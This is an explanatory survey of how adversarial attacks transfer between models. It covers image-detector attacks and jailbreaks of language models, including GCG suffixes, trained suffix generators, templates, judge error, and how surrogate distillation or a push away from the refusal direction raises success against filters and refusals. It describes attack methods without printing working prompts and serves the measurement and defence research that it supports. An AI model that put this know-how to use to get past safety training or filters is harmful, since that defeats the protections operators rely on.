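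### A fixed set of attacked images

Building a full matrix takes a lot of computation, and every new detector adds a row and a column. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) instead publishes the attacked images. Its 216,000 files come from attacking 4,800 photographs and 19,200 synthetic images from four image generators, using three algorithms at three budgets each. The attacks raise the average loss across seven detectors. A developer can run a new detector on the files in under an hour, without computing gradients.

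Their success rate is the relative fall in AUC, the measure used in the medical tests above. Because they attack real photographs too, AUC can fall below 0.5, the level of random guessing. An attack that lowers a detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.5 makes it useless but has a success rate of only 49%. A rate of 100% requires completely reversing the detector's ranking of the images. These rates can't be compared with recall.

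Eddoubi and colleagues also report a seven-by-seven matrix of success rates for attacks built on single detectors at 16/255. Attacks transferred mostly between detectors with similar architectures. Among three CLIP-based detectors, success rates were 78% to 95%, but the same attacks reached at most 5.5% on two detectors built on the convolutional network ResNet-50. Transfer again depended on direction, as attacks on one of the ResNet detectors succeeded 90.8% of the time on a detector built on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, while attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 7.7% of the time.

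Awad and colleagues also used RINE, one of the CLIP-based detectors. In their tests, attacks built on RINE nearly always fooled GramNet, but here such attacks hardly affected the two ResNet detectors. Although the measures differ, the contrast is strong enough to suggest that GramNet is unusually fragile and that RINE is not a good surrogate for convolutional detectors in general.

When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six detectors together and tested the seventh, success ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. But most of the held-out detectors were closely related to one of the six. On nine detectors not used to build the attack, success at the same budget ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%, with three below 15%. Random noise had lowered the original seven detectors' AUC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the budget, so the attack may have done little more than noise to those three. Leaving out a whole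 architecture family at a time would better predict the attack's success on an unfamiliar detector than leaving out one model.

They also recomputed the six-detector attacks on pictures from eleven more image generators. Success changed by at most about 7 points for six of the seven detectors and fell by 15 for the other. One would expect a small change from per-image attacks.

The published files were all made with one combined surrogate and can be tested on any number of victim detectors, so they cover a single row of a transfer matrix. Eddoubi and colleagues caution that a detector that passes may still fail against an attack built directly on it. Passing will also become weaker evidence over time, since developers can train on the public files.

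## Prompt attacks on language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. As with adversarial images, an attacker can build a jailbreak on one model and use it on another. Text attacks have no natural equivalent to the per-pixel limit on image attacks, because the attacker may rewrite the whole request. There is also no correct label to compare the answer with, so someone has to judge whether the model fulfilled the request.

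### What replaces the image conditions

Attackers usually build a prompt attack using a list of harmful requests. Testing the attack on requests held out from that list is like testing an image attack on new pictures, and testing it on a second list with other topics or phrasing is like testing an image attack on a new image domain. An attack can also be tested in a new language. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, transferred English attack prompts to these languages. Success averaged about 70% in Urdu and Hindi and about 59% in Nepali and Odia, which had the lowest averages.

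The victim may be a different model or a later version of the surrogate. In a deployed system, the operator also places system instructions before the user's text and often adds filters, which are separate programs that check the prompt or the answer. An attack has to get past every stage. For example, if the first filter lets through 10% of attack prompts, the model answers 60% of those, and the second filter misses 20% of the answers, the attack succeeds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2% of the time. Testing the model alone can't provide the 60% figure, because the prompts that pass the first filter may be unusually mild or well disguised.

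Chance affects these attacks more than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to each attack prompt and had another language model score them from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score. But for about a quarter of prompts, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly a fifth, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1.

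Sampling more answers also raises the success rate of prompt attacks. For example, if each answer independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. An evaluation that uses one answer from the surrogate and ten from the victim could therefore show a negative transfer gap even if the two models are identical.

### How the judge changes the gap

Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless. Most studies now use a language model as the judge. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six automatic judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. One set has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, and people labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. On this set, the judge JADES agreed with the human labels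 for 95.2% of answers, and the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench for 85.5%.

The other scores that Mu reports imply that JailbreakBench's judge recognised about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted about 30 of the 257 failures as successes. JADES recognised about 67 successes and wrongly counted about 10 failures.

These errors also distort the transfer gap. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it counts as successes. The measured rate is

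$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for the surrogate and the victim, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$m_{\text{surrogate}} - m_{\text{victim}} = (r-f)\,(p_{\text{surrogate}} - p_{\text{victim}}).$$

An imperfect judge therefore shrinks the gap. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 80% of requests on the surrogate and 2% on the victim.

| Judge | Measured on the surrogate | Measured on the victim | Measured gap |
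|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 80.0% | 2.0% | 78.0 points |
| JADES | 74.2% | 5.6% | 68.6 points |
| JailbreakBench | 62.6% | 12.9% | 49.7 points |

With JailbreakBench's judge, an attack that almost never transfers appears to work on one request in eight. Refusals are easy to recognise, so false successes would be rarer on an ordinary mix of answers than in this set. But $r$ and $f$ may also differ between the two models, for example if one often rambles without refusing, and then the measured transfer could be too high or too low. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges tended to overestimate transfer because they often counted harmless non-refusals as successes.

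Mu used the same model for every judge that needs a general-purpose language model, so the results compare the judging methods rather than the judges as released. JADES ranked first on both sets. One set comes from the same paper as JADES, so JADES's lead on the other set is better evidence.

### Suffixes, and models trained to write them

The best-known automatic attack, GCG (2023), searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the surrogate more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. The search can look for a string that works on one request, like a per-image attack, or on many requests, like a universal perturbation. In 2024 researchers trained a language model to write a new suffix for any request, much as a perturbation generator does for images.

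*AdvPrompter* (2024) split a list of 520 requests into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows how well the attack worked on the model it was trained against, so only the requests are new.

| Model | One try, training requests | One try, new requests | Ten tries, training requests | Ten tries, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56.7% | 33.4% | 93.3% | 87.5% |
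| Vicuna-13B | 48.7% | 19.5% | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% | 7.7% |

On Vicuna-7B, the success rate is 23 points lower on new requests than on training requests with one try and 6 points lower with ten, so extra tries hide most of the loss. The loss also occurs without a trained attacker. The success rate of a single GCG suffix built for many requests fell from 55.2% to 36.7% on the same model. A keyword judge scored these results, and the test set has only 104 requests, so the margin of error is about 9 points for mid-range rates. The new requests also come from the same list as the training requests, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of requests.

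*AmpleGCG* (2024) used a harder test set. It trained on 318 requests for which an earlier search had found working suffixes, and tested on 100 others, including 56 for which that search had found none. The attack tried 200 suffixes per request and counted as a success if any of them worked. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on 99% of the test requests and 99% of a second list with other topics and phrasing.

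To test closed models, the researchers trained another version of the attacker on four open models and tried it on 50 requests. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 74% of requests for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 92% for the January 2024 version and 6% for GPT-4. The higher rate on the newer GPT-3.5 shows that an update doesn't always weaken an old attack. The 99% on Llama 2 and the 6% on GPT-4 come from different versions of the attacker, and the tests on closed models used stricter judges, so the difference between the two rates is not a transfer gap.

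Published results for GCG conflict. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites transfer rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 for suffixes built on two open models. When *AmpleGCG* tested GCG as a baseline, a single suffix used for all requests succeeded on 6% to 12% of them against the two versions of GPT-3.5 and on none against GPT-4. Trying 140 suffixes per request raised the rates to 28% and 56% on GPT-3.5 and to 2% on GPT-4. The number of tries may therefore explain much of the conflict for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the model's version and the judge are more likely causes.

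Neither paper's main comparison varies the operator's instructions or adds a trained content filter around the model. The attacked models also date from early 2024 or before, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

### A second training run of the same model

Two models with the same architecture, training data and safety training can still differ, because training involves chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 billion-parameter models, three for each of 25 text collections. Other researchers had already pretrained these models (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text). Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same instruction and safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced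 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers calculated the share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between every pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation | A reliable jailbreak stays reliable | The best template stays best |
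|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not given |

The researchers used 91 templates, which are fixed wrappers that an attacker can put around any request. They counted a jailbreak as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the results nearly as much as pretraining on different data. Even when the researchers repeated a run with the same random seed, the correlation was only 0.844. Parallel computations on graphics cards don't always give exactly the same result, and small differences grow during training.

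The change is smaller for an attacker than the paper's title suggests. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model trained on the same data, where they worked 93% as often. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because the automatic judge counted many refusals as successes, and such errors on both models would make the models look more alike. An audit of the judge's labels lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

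The ranking of attack templates changes much more between models from different pretraining runs than between models that share one. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases on a model from another run with the same data, but in only 2.2% of cases on a model from the same run. Each template's score comes from just 5 to 24 prompts, which adds noise to both comparisons.

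The pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded overall, the particular run for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. These shares don't describe which prompts succeeded. They are also imprecise, and the interval for the pretraining data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

The researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. Models that shared a pretraining run again agreed more than models that shared only data, with an uncorrected correlation 0.156 higher. The automatic judge gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers, so the judge accounts for only part of the effect.

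### Similar representations

Chang and colleagues compared models by their answers, while Angell and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. They tested whether models that represent text in similar ways are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 10,329 prompts (33 kinds of jailbreak applied to 313 requests). A prompt's strength on the surrogate model is its average score over ten answers. It succeeds on the victim model if at least one of ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

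To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal activations. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. Similarity is the number of instructions on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. For example, if one model's list is A, B and C and the other's is B, C and D, the lists share two of four instructions, so the similarity is 0.5.

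They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the surrogate) predicts its success on the other (the victim). Their measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a prompt that works on the victim was stronger on the surrogate than one that fails on the victim. AUC was generally higher for more similar pairs of models. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

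The trend was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues infer that it grows stronger with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers also chose to compare the layer that best predicted transfer, which may exaggerate the result. A high AUC doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer, since a surrogate can rank the prompts perfectly even if only a handful work on the victim.

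A correlation across existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer, so the researchers also changed the similarity. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the surrogate to imitate the victim's answers to harmless instructions, a form of distillation, while keeping its own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate then worked better on the victim in all three pairs, and so did new suffixes built on the distilled surrogates.

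This is good evidence that training a surrogate to imitate the victim helps an attacker, even without any of the victim's harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because imitation also changes the surrogate's answers. It changes which prompts count as strong on the surrogate too, so the prompts tested before and after training are not the same set. Similarity levelled off early in training, and the researchers acknowledge that transfer didn't follow the same curve. Training a surrogate on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning in general.

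### Pushing away from refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied what an adversarial suffix does inside the model it attacks. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the researchers built 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests. In most of their tests, they applied a suffix built for one request to another request on the same model.

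Earlier work had found a refusal direction in such models, the difference between the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. Write $v$ for this direction, $a$ for the activations on a request, and $a'$ for the activations after adding the suffix. The suffix's push is

$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v,$$

which is large when the suffix makes the request look less like something to refuse. In a regression that also included the request's own alignment with refusal and the suffix's movement in other directions, push predicted success on all four models. With the other measures at their averages, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. In a separate analysis, greater similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one never even doubled the odds.

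Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Push again predicted which Llama suffixes would work on Qwen. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 for the regression to detect any effect.

Ball and colleagues then tested whether changing the activations also changed the success rate. When they reworded requests, the versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also built suffixes for Llama 3.2 with an extra reward for push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the two strongest.

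These effects are far smaller than the odds ratios. One likely reason is that the researchers measured push in the victim model with the suffix already in place. A model that is about to answer has, almost by definition, moved away from refusing. Push therefore describes a successful attack more than it predicts one, and an attacker without access to the victim can't measure it.

The similarity score used by Angell and colleagues needs no harmful prompts and helps in choosing a surrogate. But it is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better one way than the other between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. It also can't be used to separate good suffixes from bad ones. Push can, but it doesn't help in choosing a surrogate. The interventions in both studies changed attack success in the expected direction, and the distillation result is more useful to an attacker.

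### More than one configuration

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as which template to use or how many rounds of rewriting to allow. Papers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further figures. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one tested configuration breaks. The variant sensitivity measure is

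$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best success rate} - \text{mean success rate}}{\text{best success rate}}.$$

Suppose an attack has three configurations and a researcher tries each on five requests.

| Configuration | Requests it breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 20% |

The best rate is 60% and the mean is 40%, so the VSM is (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33. Together the configurations break requests 1 to 4, so union coverage is 80%. Someone who read only about configuration A would not know that request 4 can be broken.

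Maple and colleagues measured this with 100 requests and two published attack methods on small open models.

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
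| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Their full grids also show that the best configuration depends on the model. The configuration that broke 81% of requests on Mistral-7B broke only 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, where another broke 17%. An attacker who tuned the settings on Mistral and couldn't query Llama would have failed on nearly every Llama request. The best rate on a victim model is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a transfer attack would do, as are the best-surrogate scores in image benchmarks.

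VSM depends heavily on which configurations a researcher includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Excluding them raises the mean success rate to 21.3% and lowers the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59, though the attack is the same. VSMs from different papers are comparable only if the configurations were chosen by the same rule.

A different problem with union coverage is that it rises with the number of tries. If answers vary between samples as much as Angell and colleagues found, running a single configuration 36 times would also break more requests than running it once. Such a rerun would separate the effect of varying the settings from the effect of repetition. Judge errors also accumulate. If the judge has a 1% false success rate per answer and its errors are independent, a request that no configuration breaks would have a 30% chance of counting as broken after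 36 answers. Reporting more than the best setting is still justified, but union coverage needs a more accurate judge than a single success rate does.

### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

Testing every configuration on every model is expensive. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict a model's overall attack success rate from a few of its answers. They queried 82 models from 24 providers, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and placed models with similar answers close together. They then predicted a new model's rate from the known rates of its neighbours. The method needs no access to a model's internals.

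They used 79 of the models for prediction, splitting them at random 200 times into 50 known models and 29 test models. The task was to pick out the most susceptible quarter. Combining the neighbours' rates with the new model's own success rate on 50 prompts, instead of the full 2,622, gave an average precision of 0.94. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

Most of that accuracy came from testing the model directly. At 50 prompts, the model's own success rate had 84% of the weight in the combined estimate. The neighbouring models contributed most at five prompts or fewer, where a direct measurement is very noisy. Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing the models as a typical category of harmful ones, so a rough first estimate may not require any harmful requests.

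A random split can put versions of the same model on both sides of the split, which makes prediction easier. Holding out all models from some providers would be a harder test. The method also predicts the average success of a fixed set of prompts, not which prompts will succeed. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that the average is easier to predict, since training data explained about half of the variation in how often a model breaks but little of the variation in which prompts break it.

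Helm and colleagues also found this approach useful for 100 versions of one small model that differed only in their system instructions. This matters because operators change instructions far more often than developers train models.

### Pictures as jailbreaks

Some language models also accept pictures, which attackers can manipulate as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised pictures to make a model comply with any harmful request that came with them. They studied more than 40 open models and found that the pictures hardly ever worked on models they had not been optimised against. Attacks transferred partially between models with the same starting point and slightly different training data, and between different stages in the training of a single model. Optimising a picture against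 a group of models that closely resembled the target also improved transfer.

This result was surprising because adversarial pictures transfer between classifiers and suffixes transfer between language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation. In most vision-language models, a vision network and an adapter turn the picture into activations, which the language model receives alongside the text. Each model's adapter does this differently, so an attacked picture affects the language model much like a perturbation of its internal representations. Such perturbations rarely transfer, as the same paper found for image classifiers.

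Adversarial text suffixes sometimes transferred between vision-language models. The researchers built each suffix on two surrogate models and tested it on 14 others without an image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the surrogate and victim models contained the same language model.

They also fine-tuned a single Llama model to produce 13 variants. Attacks that insert activations directly consistently transferred between these variants, though they had almost always failed between independently developed models. The average cosine similarity between two variants' activations was above 0.9, against less than 0.05 for independent models. Centred kernel alignment, another similarity measure, was less informative because it reached 0.99 for some independent pairs too. It ignores rotations, so two models can score high while storing the same information along different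 axes, and an inserted perturbation transfers only if the axes match. Text prompts don't depend on matching axes. This may be why the neighbour lists used by Angell and colleagues can predict the transfer of text jailbreaks even though they also ignore rotations.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a picture that works across requests and models, unlike the attacks that failed in 2024. It also reports that earlier attacks often failed after minor changes in architecture. The attack described earlier that reached over 90% on commercial models didn't have to overcome a refusal, because it changed what a model recognised in a picture.

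### From small open models to deployed systems

Researchers have practical reasons for studying small models. Chang and colleagues needed several complete pretraining runs on the same data, which cost far more for larger models. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because querying them in every configuration would have been too expensive. The representation study includes models with up to 70 billion parameters. The 82-model study includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these are several generations old as of December 2026.

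The measurement problems should also affect current systems. Whatever the size of the model, sampled answers vary, judges make mistakes, and reporting the best of many configurations overstates an attack's success. The success rates themselves will probably differ. In *IndicJR*, attacks nearly always worked on the open models and less often on those behind a commercial interface. Filters and newer safety training probably widen that difference for fixed, published prompts. But low success with old prompts shows little about how an attacker who adapts to the system would do, just as an unadapted attack can't show that an image defence is robust.

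It is harder to know how an update affects jailbreaks. The correlation of 0.984 between models from one pretraining run is close to a best case, because the two models differ only in the order of their later training examples. Jailbreaks may survive less well when a company updates a product, since even with the same base model it may change the safety data, the system instructions and the filters together. Their success can also rise, as it did between the two versions of GPT-3.5. As with saved pictures and image services, rerunning a fixed set of prompts after each update would show how well old attacks work on the new version, if the judge and the number of answers per prompt stay the same. Finding new attacks would require a separate search.

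As with image services, an outside tester often can't tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Helm and colleagues, for instance, counted a request as refused if the provider blocked it. This is the right way to measure the whole service, but it gives the same score to a model that refuses reliably and a weak model behind a good filter. The two would behave very differently if someone bypassed the filter or the operator switched it off. The operator can measure the difference by running the same prompts with the filters on and off.
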